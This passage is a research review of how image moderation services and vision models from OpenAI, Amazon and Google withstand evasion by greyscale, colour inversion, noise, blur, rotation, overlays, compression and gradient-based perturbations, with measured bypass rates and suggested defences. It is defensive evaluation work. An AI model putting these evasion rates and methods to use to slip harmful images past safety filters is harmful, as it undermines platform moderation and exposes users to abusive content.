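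They also computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.92 for OpenAI and 0.83 for Amazon. OpenAI's model therefore separated the two groups better but flagged far fewer pictures, as happens with a high threshold. The pictures were synthetic, and those counted as sexual included mild cases, so the recall figures do not carry over to ordinary pornography. They do show that a cut-off of 0.5 can be much stricter in one service than in another.

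A high threshold also makes evasion easier, so it could account for part of OpenAI's weakness on greyscale, and customers might reduce that weakness by lowering the threshold. The same reasoning makes Amazon's result on inversion look worse. Amazon's service flagged sexual pictures more readily than OpenAI's, so their scores should have had further to fall before dropping below the threshold, yet it stopped flagging 44% of them when they were inverted.

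### Larger losses outside pornography

OpenAI's filter was much easier to evade on the other two datasets. One consists of 3,010 pictures from the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench. The other is Hateful Memes, which contains 11,605 memes whose meaning often depends on the caption and picture together.

| OpenAI's omni-moderation | LSPD | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
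| Pictures flagged before alteration | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Success rate: greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Success rate: channel swap | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Success rate: colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

The service flagged only 23% of the UnsafeBench pictures, but the dataset also contains harmless ones, so the remaining 77% are not all misses.

The most likely reason for the higher success rates is that more of the flagged pictures were close to the threshold. LSPD consists of fairly uniform, explicit pornography, which should get high scores. The flagged pictures in the other datasets are more varied and probably include many borderline cases. Greyscale and the channel swap change pictures in quite different ways, yet their success rates were nearly the same on UnsafeBench, and also on Hateful Memes. That would make sense if about one flagged picture in seven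 is so close to the threshold that almost any change of colour moves it below the threshold. If so, the two transformations should unflag largely the same pictures, which anyone with the raw results could check.

The results with adjustable alterations fit this account. On the memes, success rates were already high under a strict similarity limit. On the pornography, they started low and climbed steeply as the limit loosened, as expected if most pictures have a wide margin that only a strong alteration can overcome. On UnsafeBench, the rise was steadier and more moderate.

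Alecci and colleagues take the memes as evidence that simple transformations affect hateful content whose meaning arises from text and image together. The data cannot support this because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service does not check images for hate. If Alecci and colleagues sent only the pictures, the filter must have flagged the 1,337 memes for sexual, violent or self-harm content. Most of the dataset passed before any alteration, and the 21% success rate for inversion concerns only those flags. It does not show how well a filter that checks for hate would withstand such transformations.

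Within UnsafeBench, self-harm was the easiest category to get past the filter at every similarity limit, averaged over all transformations. Sexual content came next, and violence was the hardest at most limits. Giakoumoglou and his co-authors found the same order in OpenAI's recall on unaltered pictures: 14.9% for self-harm, 30.4% for sexual content and 68.6% for violence. The self-harm figure comes from only about 94 pictures, of which the filter caught 14. The filter's AUC for self-harm was 0.95, so it ranked these pictures very well but scored most of them below 0.5.

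Both findings could be explained if OpenAI's filter tends to give self-harm pictures low scores. Most would then score below the threshold, and the rest would be so close to it that a small alteration would bring them under. Nobody has tested this directly, but a platform could do so by checking the scores of its own flagged pictures. If the explanation is right, a lower threshold for self-harm would improve both recall and robustness. It might add only a modest number of false flags, since 14 of the filter's 15 self-harm flags in the October test were right.

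### How strong an alteration had to be

Alecci and colleagues also used the same 1,000 pornographic pictures to look for the weakest version of each adjustable transformation that changed OpenAI's decision. They raised the strength step by step across the tested range. The share of flagged pictures that got through at one strength or another was 100% for Gaussian noise, 99.6% for salt-and-pepper noise, 89.1% for Gaussian blur and 86.0% for box blur, a cruder form of averaging.

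These figures include pictures that the alteration had badly degraded, because this part of the study had no similarity limit. With salt-and-pepper noise, 277 of OpenAI's 912 flagged pictures passed at a similarity of at least 0.6, and 908 passed without a limit. About 630 pictures therefore got through only when the noise exceeded what the main comparison allowed, unless many pictures pass with light noise and are flagged again with heavier noise.

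Alecci and colleagues conclude that low or moderate strengths are often enough. For both kinds of noise, half of the pictures whose result changed had done so by roughly 40% of the maximum strength tested. That percentage depends on the maximum the researchers chose, and if they had doubled it, the same pictures would have changed by roughly 20%. The wide variation between pictures is a more useful result. Some passed after very slight changes, while others needed far stronger ones. An uploader who can test many versions of a picture would quickly find the ones that pass easily, but the average success rate the platform sees would hide them.

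### Possible reasons for the sensitivity to colour and noise

None of the three companies has published enough for outsiders to trace these errors to their cause, so the explanations here are hypotheses.

Amazon's service does not seem to rely heavily on skin colour, although older pornography classifiers show signs of that shortcut. Greyscale removes skin colour, while the channel swap and inversion replace it, so a detector that relied on it heavily should do badly on all three. Amazon's service lost only 1.8% of its flagged pictures to greyscale and 3.1% to the channel swap. Unlike the other two changes, inversion also reverses light and dark, so that shadows become highlights, and Amazon's model may depend on normal shading to recognise bodies.

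Training may explain why the other two services coped better. Some common augmentation methods include inverting an image's colours, and a model trained on many correctly labelled negatives is likely to depend less on the direction of the light. Pretraining on a very large and varied set of images could have a similar effect. This second explanation is at least plausible for OpenAI, because GPT-4o was trained on a great many images before being adapted for moderation. Public information gives no basis for preferring either explanation for Google.

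Converting pornographic pictures to greyscale got about three times as many past OpenAI's filter as swapping their colour channels did, even though the swap makes pictures look much stranger. One guess is that the model learned to associate black-and-white nudes with art photography and is less likely to flag them. Comparing its scores for artistic and plainly pornographic pictures, in colour and in greyscale, would test this.

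Noise is different because it corrupts every part of the picture. Blur removes fine detail, but a filter already discards much of that detail when it shrinks the upload, so mild blur may remove little that the model would have used. This would explain why 11% to 14% of the pictures stayed flagged at every level of blur, while almost none stayed flagged at every level of noise.

Inversion is easier for a platform to undo than salt-and-pepper noise. Inverting a picture a second time restores the original, so a platform could send both the upload and its negative to the service and act if either is flagged. This should recover nearly all of the 423 pictures that Amazon's service missed after inversion, but it would double the number of queries and might raise the false positive rate. Salt-and-pepper noise destroys the pixels it replaces, so a platform can only estimate what was there.

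### What the comparison says about general filters

Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing conventional classifiers with services built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) does not by itself provide a reliable security boundary. Their results for OpenAI's filter, the only one of the three known to use such a model, support this. Noise within the similarity limit made the filter miss 30% of the pornography it had previously flagged, and inversion made it miss a third of the UnsafeBench pictures it had previously flagged.

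The study cannot establish the much stronger claim that the move to general filters has made moderation less robust, because either Amazon or Google could by now be using a large multimodal model. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* describes Amazon's service only as "deep learning powered", which fits almost any design. Robinson (2016), then a developer advocate at Google, wrote that its service used the same models as Google SafeSearch, but that was ten years before the test. According to AWS (2024), a new moderation model in February of that year added 26 labels and the ability to identify animated and illustrated content.

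Even if Amazon's and Google's services are both conventional classifiers, the results would not show that one type of model is consistently more robust. OpenAI's filter would be far more robust than one of them to inversion and noise, less robust than both to greyscale, and about as robust as Google's to the other changes in the main results. The differences between companies would be large enough to hide any difference between types of model.

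The services do not divide neatly into narrow and broad by policy coverage either. For images, OpenAI's filter covers three broad areas of harm. Google's rates five properties, only some of which are harms: adult content, violence, racy content, medical content and spoofs. Amazon's sorts its many labels into three levels. By this measure, Amazon's older service looks at least as broad as OpenAI's, which is built on GPT-4o, so Amazon's poor result on inversion is not evidence for or against narrow filters.

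Unmatched thresholds weaken the comparison further. To match them, the researchers would have needed to adjust each service until it flagged the same small share of a set of harmless pictures, and only then alter the unsafe ones. Google's scale allows just a handful of settings, so the match would have been rough. The study measured only changes from unsafe to safe, so it doesn't show whether Google's strong results come with more false flags. Customers also choose their own settings, and AWS advises them to try several confidence thresholds on their own data, so the evasion rates they face may differ from those that Alecci and colleagues found.

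The test lacked a baseline, so the most useful addition would have been a free specialised classifier of known design, such as NudeNet or LAION's detector, run on the same 1,000 pictures under the same similarity limits. Alecci and colleagues also left out LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 because these need suitable hardware, and they suggest testing open-weight models in future work. The noise tests in UnsafeBench include both types of filter, but under different conditions.

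The age of OpenAI's model is another reason for caution. OpenAI's information sheet from June 2026 still describes the September 2024 version, so the test a month later probably measured a filter almost two years old. A filter built on a newer model might do better or worse.

By early December 2026, apparently none of the three companies had replied publicly to the study and no one had replicated it. The October work by Giakoumoglou and colleagues comes closest to a replication because it covers two of the same services, but they did not transform the pictures. The study's seven transformations did not include rotation, overlays or compression, and no comparable commercial test covers these changes either, although ordinary users often turn, caption and compress pictures.

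## Rotation, overlays and compression

Rotating a picture by 90 degrees keeps every pixel but moves nearly all of them. An overlay covers or fades parts of the picture, and compression discards fine detail throughout. Researchers have mostly tested these changes on pictures of ordinary objects and scenes, so the results measure the robustness of the underlying models and are only indirect evidence about filters.

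### How rotation affects the two main designs

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. If an object moves to the left, the detectors' responses move with it and remain useful to the later layers. The design does not help with rotation in this way, because a detector for vertical edges stops responding when the edge becomes horizontal. Another detector may respond to the edge, but the later layers have learned to recognise certain arrangements, such as a head above a pair of shoulders, and a rotated picture no longer matches them.

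A vision transformer adds numbers to each patch of a picture to encode its place in the grid. Without them, it would treat the patches as an unordered collection. A quarter turn clockwise moves the top left patch to the top right and turns its contents, so both the patches and their positions are unfamiliar to the model. At other angles, the patch borders also cut through the picture differently, and the software has to crop the corners or fill them with a blank colour.

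Both designs can learn to recognise rotated pictures if their training includes enough of them. But most training photographs are probably upright, and *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why multimodal models treat upright as the default. A filter adapted from such a model will have the same bias unless its developers add rotated pictures to its training. The bias can affect ordinary uploads, because many phones save a photograph sideways and record in the file how to rotate it for display. If a platform deletes that record without rotating the picture, its filter will receive the picture sideways.

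### Naming an orientation and recognising the content

Niu and colleagues showed multimodal models photographs at four orientations and asked them to pick the right angle from four options, so guessing would score 25%. They first removed pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are. The table gives some of the results for a set of 50 photographs, with angles measured counter-clockwise.

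| Orientation named correctly | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The models in the table were good at recognising when a picture was upright, and the three commercial ones usually recognised when it was upside down. None could reliably tell the two sideways orientations apart. In a simpler test on a larger set, GPT-4o had to say whether each sideways picture was turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of the 600 pictures, although half of the 600 were turned clockwise.

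These errors do not show that a filter would miss rotated pictures. If an encoder produced exactly the same output at every angle, a model using it could identify the orientation only by chance, but a filter using it would be completely robust to rotation. A model might also detect that a picture is upside down and still fail to recognise what is in it.

Tests of whether models recognise the content are more relevant, but the available ones have flaws. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave six multimodal models pairs of pictures, with the second turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All six models correctly named the main object in photographs every time. When asked whether turning the first picture could produce the second, four open models from the Qwen family scored between 50% and 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93%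 and GPT-5.2 99.5%. Models may recognise turned objects well even when they cannot follow the rotation, but this test cannot confirm it, because the models also saw the upright picture when they named the object and could have ignored the turned one.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing one picture at a time. Nine open models answered questions about 68 pictures, first in their original orientation and then upside down. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 75% on the original views and from 41% to 59% on the upside-down ones, and every model lost between 12 and 19 percentage points. This would be a serious loss for a filter, but the researchers had chosen pictures that mean one thing upright and another upside down, and the second meaning may be harder to see. On images of short strings, most of the models read both views almost perfectly.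 These strings also become other readable strings when turned upside down, so the result does not show that the models can read ordinary text that way.

The same models could rarely tell from the original picture what it would show after a half turn. The best got 26% right on the pictures and 6% on the strings. Telling a general filter to consider how an upload would look from other angles is therefore unlikely to help much.

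*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemma 3, the model behind ShieldGemma 2, described pictures at six angles. In one case, the description no longer matched the original scene after the picture was rotated. One example doesn't establish an error rate, and the test used Gemma 3 without the moderation training Google gave ShieldGemma 2.

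### What rotation could do to a filter's score

Qiu and colleagues also tested four vision encoders directly, measuring how much each encoder's output changed when they rotated images of letters and other written characters. The outputs changed little up to about 30 degrees, then changed more as the angle grew. DINOv2's output changed the most. It learned from images without captions. The outputs of SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, and the encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed less.

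Rotating a picture can change an encoder's output without changing the classifier's verdict. Suppose a small classifier turns the encoder's output x into a score by computing w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If rotation changes the output to x′, the score changes by w·(x′ − x). Even a large change in the output has no effect on the score if it is at right angles to w, while a small change in the wrong direction can stop a borderline picture from being flagged. The similarity measurements are therefore not enough to predict how often rotation would defeat a filter such as Q16, which works directly on CLIP's output. Rotation may also affect photographs differently from letters.

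Platforms can reduce the risk by checking several rotated copies of each upload. Niu and colleagues tried a related method for identifying a picture's orientation. They rotated each picture into all four positions, asked the model for each copy's orientation, corrected the answers for the added rotation and took the most common result. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80% to 88% for every orientation. Without it, its accuracy at the worst angle was 21%.

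A platform can check rotated images without first detecting their orientation. As with inverted colours, it can check several copies, here one at each of the four quarter turns, and act if any is flagged. One copy will always be within 45 degrees of upright, and exactly upright if the uploader rotated the image by a quarter turn. This takes four times as many checks. If the false positive rate is 1% on each copy, the combined rate would be between 1% and 4%, depending on how often the errors occur on copies of the same picture.

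Training is another option, but Niu and colleagues had limited success with it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs to name orientations. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but on sideways pictures, losses at one angle kept offsetting gains at the other. This problem may not affect moderation, where the correct label is the same at every angle and the model doesn't have to tell left from right.

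The evidence on how rotation affects actual filters comes from older specialised classifiers. In the 2019 study of Chinese platforms, Google's and Yahoo's pornography classifiers did much better at some angles than at others. Apparently nobody has published the same test on a general filter.

### Google's obfuscation benchmark

An overlay can hide the pixels beneath it or mix with them. For an overlay with opacity a, each new pixel is (1 − a) times the original plus a times the overlay. At an opacity of one half, the original keeps half its contrast, and the overlay adds its own edges and colours.

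The early layers of a convolutional network respond to the edges an overlay adds just as they do to the picture's own. A vision transformer may have an advantage if the overlay covers only one corner, because most patches stay clean and the model can use those. A pattern repeated across the whole picture affects every patch and removes that advantage.

The broadest test of such changes is the 2023 benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues at Google. It contains 22 obfuscations, meaning strong and often obvious alterations that leave the subject recognisable. They resemble alterations the team had seen people use against Google's image policy classifiers. The set includes colour changes, rotation and other distortions, overlays of text, icons and photographs, and pictures placed inside other pictures. Developers may train on 19 of the obfuscations, with three reserved for testing: a coloured pattern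 over a grey version of the picture, areas of reduced contrast, and the picture shown in perspective inside another photograph.

For each obfuscation, Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one large convolutional network. They then inspected 50 examples and weakened the alteration if more than two had become unrecognisable. Choosing settings against one network may have made the benchmark slightly harder for that family of networks than for others.

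The pictures come from ImageNet and show objects such as dogs, boats and clocks, grouped into 16 broad classes. More than half of the test pictures in those classes show dogs, so the researchers gave each class equal weight. The main score is worst-case accuracy, which credits a model for a picture only if it classifies all three held-out versions correctly. A model that is right on 80% of pictures under each obfuscation could have a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 40% to 80%, and it would score 51% if its errors were independent. This scoring suits a platform whose users can try several alterations until one works.

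The best of the 38 pretrained models, a vision transformer, reached a worst-case accuracy of about 62%. Different models failed on different pictures, so the score would rise to 80% if a picture counted as correct whenever either that transformer or a large CLIP model got it right. No real system could choose between the two models this well, because it would not know which one was right.

### Broad pretraining against training for the task

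One comparison in the benchmark resembles that between general and specialised filters. Stimberg and colleagues compared CLIP with a classifier that had the same vision encoder but was trained for the task. They used CLIP "zero-shot", matching each picture to written descriptions of the ImageNet classes without training it on those classes. CLIP did slightly worse on the coloured pattern and the low-contrast areas but better on the perspective obfuscation.

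Stimberg and colleagues suggest that CLIP had already seen similar pictures during pretraining, since a photograph of a picture on a screen or behind glass looks natural. If so, broad pretraining would help most when an alteration resembles something common on the web, and less against artificial patterns that people rarely post for innocent reasons.

The comparison is limited evidence about filters. The trained classifier had to distinguish many kinds of object, so it was not as narrow as a nudity detector. CLIP also has no language model that could reason about a policy. The two models probably shared only the design of their vision encoder, not its weights. If so, they differed in pretraining data as well as in training for the task.

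Larger models generally did better within each family, but more pretraining data did not always help. One family of convolutional networks improved on every obfuscation after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, had mixed results, and a vision transformer that the team trained itself gained little. The largest ConvNeXt also beat the best vision transformer on 8 of the 22 obfuscations. Cutting images into patches therefore does not guarantee greater robustness, particularly as ConvNeXt's first layer also does this.

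### Training on obfuscated pictures

Even small networks became accurate on the 19 obfuscations they were trained on, but they improved much less on the three held-out ones. A large convolutional network trained on all 19 did clearly worse on the held-out set than the larger pretrained models, none of which had been trained on any of the obfuscations.

A specialised classifier retrained on caught evasions may therefore handle those tricks better than a new general filter, while the general filter may cope better with tricks that are new to both. Testing only on past evasions would favour the specialised classifier, and testing only on new ones could favour the general filter.

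When Stimberg and colleagues added obfuscations to the training data one at a time, the returns diminished unevenly. Accuracy on the held-out set jumped after certain additions and otherwise stayed almost flat. The jumps came from obfuscations related to the held-out ones. Training on text overlays, for instance, helped with the coloured pattern. Training on a few different types of obfuscation is therefore probably more useful than training on many variants of one type. The extra training also slightly raised accuracy on clean pictures.

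All seven general augmentation methods in the study also raised worst-case accuracy. The best was MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. It did especially well against overlays, which makes sense because a blended picture looks much like one with a transparent photograph over it. AugMix, one of the strongest methods against ordinary noise and blur, did not improve accuracy on the perspective obfuscation.

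Training models against optimised perturbations made them less robust to obfuscations. This training trains a model to ignore tiny changes to many pixels, while obfuscations often change the picture drastically. Training on obfuscations gave no protection against optimised perturbations, so a platform concerned about both needs to test and defend against each separately.

### Masks and model size

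A later study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), tested newer encoders on more kinds of overlay. It ran 36 vision models on ImageNet pictures with colour changes, changed backgrounds, common kinds of damage and semi-transparent geometric masks. Its attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the alteration. The table shows selected models, with their average rate for changes in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, and their rates for the faintest and most opaque versions of one mask.

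| Model | Parameters | Training images | Colour changes | Faintest mask | Most opaque mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 7.4% | 40.5% | 99.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 428 million | 400 million | 9.6% | 25.6% | 78.2% |
| SigLIP-SO400 | 878 million | 22 billion | 5.6% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 22 billion | 7.5% | 26.1% | 96.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 3.2% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
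| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 1.9% | 4.7% | 26.6% |

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, was about as robust to colour changes as PaliGemma but performed very poorly under the masks. Robustness to one alteration is a poor predictor of robustness to another, even when both are masks. SwinV2-L, a vision transformer trained for ImageNet, was the most robust of the six models to the mask in the table, but with a denser mask the attack success rate was 47.2% against SwinV2-L and 18.3% against DINOv2-G.

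Across all 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that attack success rates fell as models and training sets grew. Taken separately, ten times more training images went with a rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually also have large training sets, so the researchers fitted both factors together:

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

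In this formula, the expected rate depends almost entirely on model size. A tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by less than half a point.

If the relationship held for filters, it would favour general ones, which tend to be much larger than specialised classifiers. PaliGemma, the largest of the 36 models in the study and the only one that combines a vision encoder with a language model, gives reason to doubt this, because it was far from the most robust. The formula predicts an average attack success rate of about 14% for a model with its size and training data. Its results on four of the six groups of alterations put its average above 24%, even if it made no errors on the other two. Zimmerli and colleagues tested PaliGemma by adding a small classifier to its frozen features, so it might have done better when answering questions in words.

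Data quality may explain some of the exceptions. DINOv2-G had the lowest overall rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. But selection can also create weaknesses. One CLIP model trained on a strictly filtered dataset handled colour changes better than a similar model trained on more loosely selected images, but did worse under the most opaque mask in the table (87.7% against 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filtering had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Developers could introduce the same weakness by removing awkward pictures when they clean a moderation dataset.

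Fine-tuning made a small network much more robust to masks. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures, half of which had a faint mask, then compared it with other models and six people on a task with ten kinds of object. Under the heaviest mask in that test, people were right 93% of the time, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a mid-sized DINOv2 model 87%, a CLIP model 69%, and the original ResNet-50 26%. The fine-tuned network was also robust to masks of other shapes, but it was less accurate on masks in new colours. Training on several colour schemes reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

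Like the obfuscation benchmark, these results show that a small network can match far larger ones on alterations close to those in its training data. The range of alterations that are close enough can be narrow, since a change of colour was enough to lose part of the benefit.

No comparable experiment has used moderation filters. The altered advertisements on Tieba and Weibo do not show the effect of overlays alone, because the uploaders had often changed the pictures in other ways too. Text on a picture can also change how a multimodal model interprets it, which is a different problem from covering the picture up.

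### Compression and resizing

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. The software divides the strength of each pattern by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. When it opens the file, it multiplies that number by q. Any pattern with a strength below q/2 rounds to zero and disappears. Stronger compression uses larger steps, especially for fine patterns, and eventually leaves visible block edges and false colours.

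JPEG compression adds block edges that can trigger a convolutional network's early edge detectors, and it removes real texture that would have triggered them. In a vision transformer, compression changes the contents of the patches but not their positions, so it disturbs the layout of the picture much less than rotation does. Nearly all filters will also have been trained on many JPEG files, so their training should cover ordinary compression.

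How much compression damage reaches the model depends on resizing. If a filter shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 320, each 8-pixel block becomes less than one pixel wide, and most of the block edges average out. In a picture only 640 pixels wide, the blocks would still be 4 pixels wide. Compression should therefore matter most for small pictures and for those that people have saved and shared many times.

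Resizing also removes information. An object 200 pixels wide in the large photograph would be 16 pixels wide after shrinking, about the width of a single patch in many vision transformers. Someone viewing the full-size picture could recognise the object easily, but the filter might have too little detail to recognise it. A filter with a larger input size, or one that also checks enlarged sections of the picture, would lose less.

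Platforms often make several copies of an upload at different sizes and levels of compression. The filter may check one copy while users see another, so a borderline picture could get different verdicts depending on which copy the platform submits. Robustness tests should use images resized and re-encoded in the same way as the copy the live filter checks.

The measurements on multimodal models concern question answering and other general tasks. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers first estimated how much distortion each model could tolerate before detecting a difference. JPEG compression below that level did not change any answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of visual questions. This is reassuring about mild compression but not surprising, because the level was chosen to be one the models could tolerate. Heavy compression changed an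 average of 16% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is not an error rate, since some changes may have corrected wrong answers.

Lost detail only partly explains such failures. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025), which covers more than a million compressed images, separates failures caused by information that compression destroyed from those where the information survived but the model failed to use it because the picture looked unfamiliar. Only the second kind can be fixed. Adding a component that adapts the model to compressed pictures improved performance by 10% to 30% across different formats and levels of compression. If filters behave similarly, a platform could catch some of the pictures it misses because of heavy compression by adding compressed copies to the training data.

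GPT-4o's stability is a mildly good sign for OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o, but the two may respond differently. A model can give the same answer to a visual question with less confidence, and a similar drop in a filter's score could leave a borderline picture unflagged.

Apparently no one has published a measurement of how compression alone affects either type of filter. The obfuscation benchmark does not include compression. Zimmerli and colleagues used a standard set of damaged pictures that does include it, but they reported only averages over 19 kinds of damage.

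### Which alterations have a direct test

No study appears to have directly compared specialised and general filters on the same unsafe pictures after rotation, overlays or compression. Alecci and colleagues included none of these alterations in their commercial test. The closest comparison is for overlays, where the obfuscation benchmark tests zero-shot CLIP against a classifier trained for the task, but only on ordinary objects. For rotation, there are results for specialised pornography classifiers but no matching ones for general filters. There is no direct test of compression on either type of filter.

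## Specialised and general filters compared on the same images

UnsafeBench, a benchmark that Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in November 2025, comes closest to a direct comparison of the two types of filter. It tests five conventional classifiers, which are small and have no language model, and three multimodal models on about 10,000 images. Qu and colleagues then tested seven of the eight with faint random noise and with optimised perturbations. The multimodal models kept more of their correct answers under the optimised perturbations, but the attack was probably weaker against them, and later attacks on newer general filters succeeded far more often.

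### The pictures and the eight filters

The researchers searched for pictures using 158 keywords based on OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator DALL·E. The policy had 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The searches returned 5,815 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and 7,117 AI-generated ones from the online gallery Lexica. Three of the researchers labelled them and discarded 2,786 as impossible to judge, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. The safe ones also came from searches for unsafe content, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary uploads.

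The labels are somewhat uncertain. Qu and colleagues reported the labellers' agreement as 0.47 in the first version of the paper and 0.697 in the published version, for the same numbers of pictures, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the published version, they also reported that 78% of the annotations agreed. Some of the filters' apparent errors are therefore disagreements about the label.

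Three of the five conventional classifiers are the older NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's sexual-content detector. The other two also build on CLIP. MultiHeaded has five small classifiers, each for a different kind of harm, trained on 800 AI-generated pictures. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion compares CLIP's output for a picture with its outputs for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude".

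The multimodal models were LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and a preview version of GPT-4V, all from 2023 and none adapted for moderation. By 2026, researchers were testing filters fine-tuned for moderation, such as LlavaGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, and prompting newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The small classifiers have stayed in use longer. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, still used Q16 and NudeNet to count inappropriate pictures, although its version of NudeNet was the current detector, not the older classifier in UnsafeBench.

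Q16 covers nine of the 11 categories and NudeNet covers only one, but both count as conventional, so the results cannot isolate the effect of policy coverage.

### Detection before any alteration

Sexual content allows the widest comparison, because every filter except Q16 covers it.

| F1 for sexual content | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (older version) | 0.650 | 0.596 |
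| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

GPT-4V did best on real pictures, but Stable Diffusion's filter beat both open multimodal models. On AI-generated pictures, the training data seems to have mattered more than the type of model. NudeNet and LAION's detector, which were trained on real pictures, did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on them.

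Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.709, compared with 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. Researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it. The pair had an F1 of 0.665 on the categories it covers, so two small classifiers together may have matched or beaten a general model of the time.

For hateful pictures, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V (0.533 against 0.423). GPT-4V missed fewer of them (14.4%, against 30.6% for Q16) but flagged more of the harmless pictures in that category (42.5%, against 16.6% for Q16). A platform worried mainly about missed hate might still prefer GPT-4V if it had enough reviewers to check the false flags.

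GPT-4V's results also depended on the instruction. Its overall F1 was 0.61 with the bare request, and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two instructions that defined the prohibited content. Qu and colleagues therefore asked each multimodal model three times, with a different wording each time, and took the majority answer.

### What an optimised perturbation does

For a conventional classifier, the attacker looks for the change Δ that solves

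maximise L(θ, x + Δ, y), with |Δᵢ| < 0.01 for every pixel value i.

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's learned weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.01 allows each pixel value to change by about two and a half of its 255 steps, which is too little for most people to notice.

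Small pixel changes shift a model's score much more when they are chosen to push it in the same direction than when they are random. Suppose a score depends equally on n pixel values, and changing one of them by a small amount d shifts the score by g·d. If every change pushes the same way, the total shift is n·g·d. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically total about √n·g·d. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the optimised shift would be nearly 400 times as large. Real models are not this simple, and the ratio is smaller when some pixels matter more than others, but random noise within the same limit is still a far weaker test than optimised changes.

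For a model that answers in words, the formula needs a change. Pushing LLaVA away from "the image is safe" might produce an irrelevant sentence instead of the word "unsafe". Qu and colleagues therefore set the opposite verdict as a target, y_target, and searched for the change that brings the model closest to it:

minimise L(θ, x + Δ, y_target), with the same limit on Δ.

An ordinary classifier has only two possible answers, so moving away from one means moving towards the other, and the two problems are equivalent.

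The comparison used three gradient-based attacks. The simplest takes a single step in the direction given by the gradient. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. DeepFool also works in steps, but looks for the shortest route across the line between "safe" and "unsafe". The comparison excluded GPT-4V because OpenAI gives outsiders no access to its gradients.

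### Robust accuracy of seven filters

For each filter, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 pictures from those it had classified correctly. The table gives average robust accuracy on real pictures.

| Robust accuracy | Random noise | Single step | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (older version) | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
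| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |

The multimodal models did better on average, scoring 0.563 to 0.725 against 0.299 to 0.507 for the conventional classifiers, but these averages include random noise, which hardly affected any filter. Without it, LLaVA averages 0.65, InstructBLIP 0.42 and the best conventional classifiers 0.34. InstructBLIP's lead is modest, and it did worse than three of the five conventional classifiers under DeepFool.

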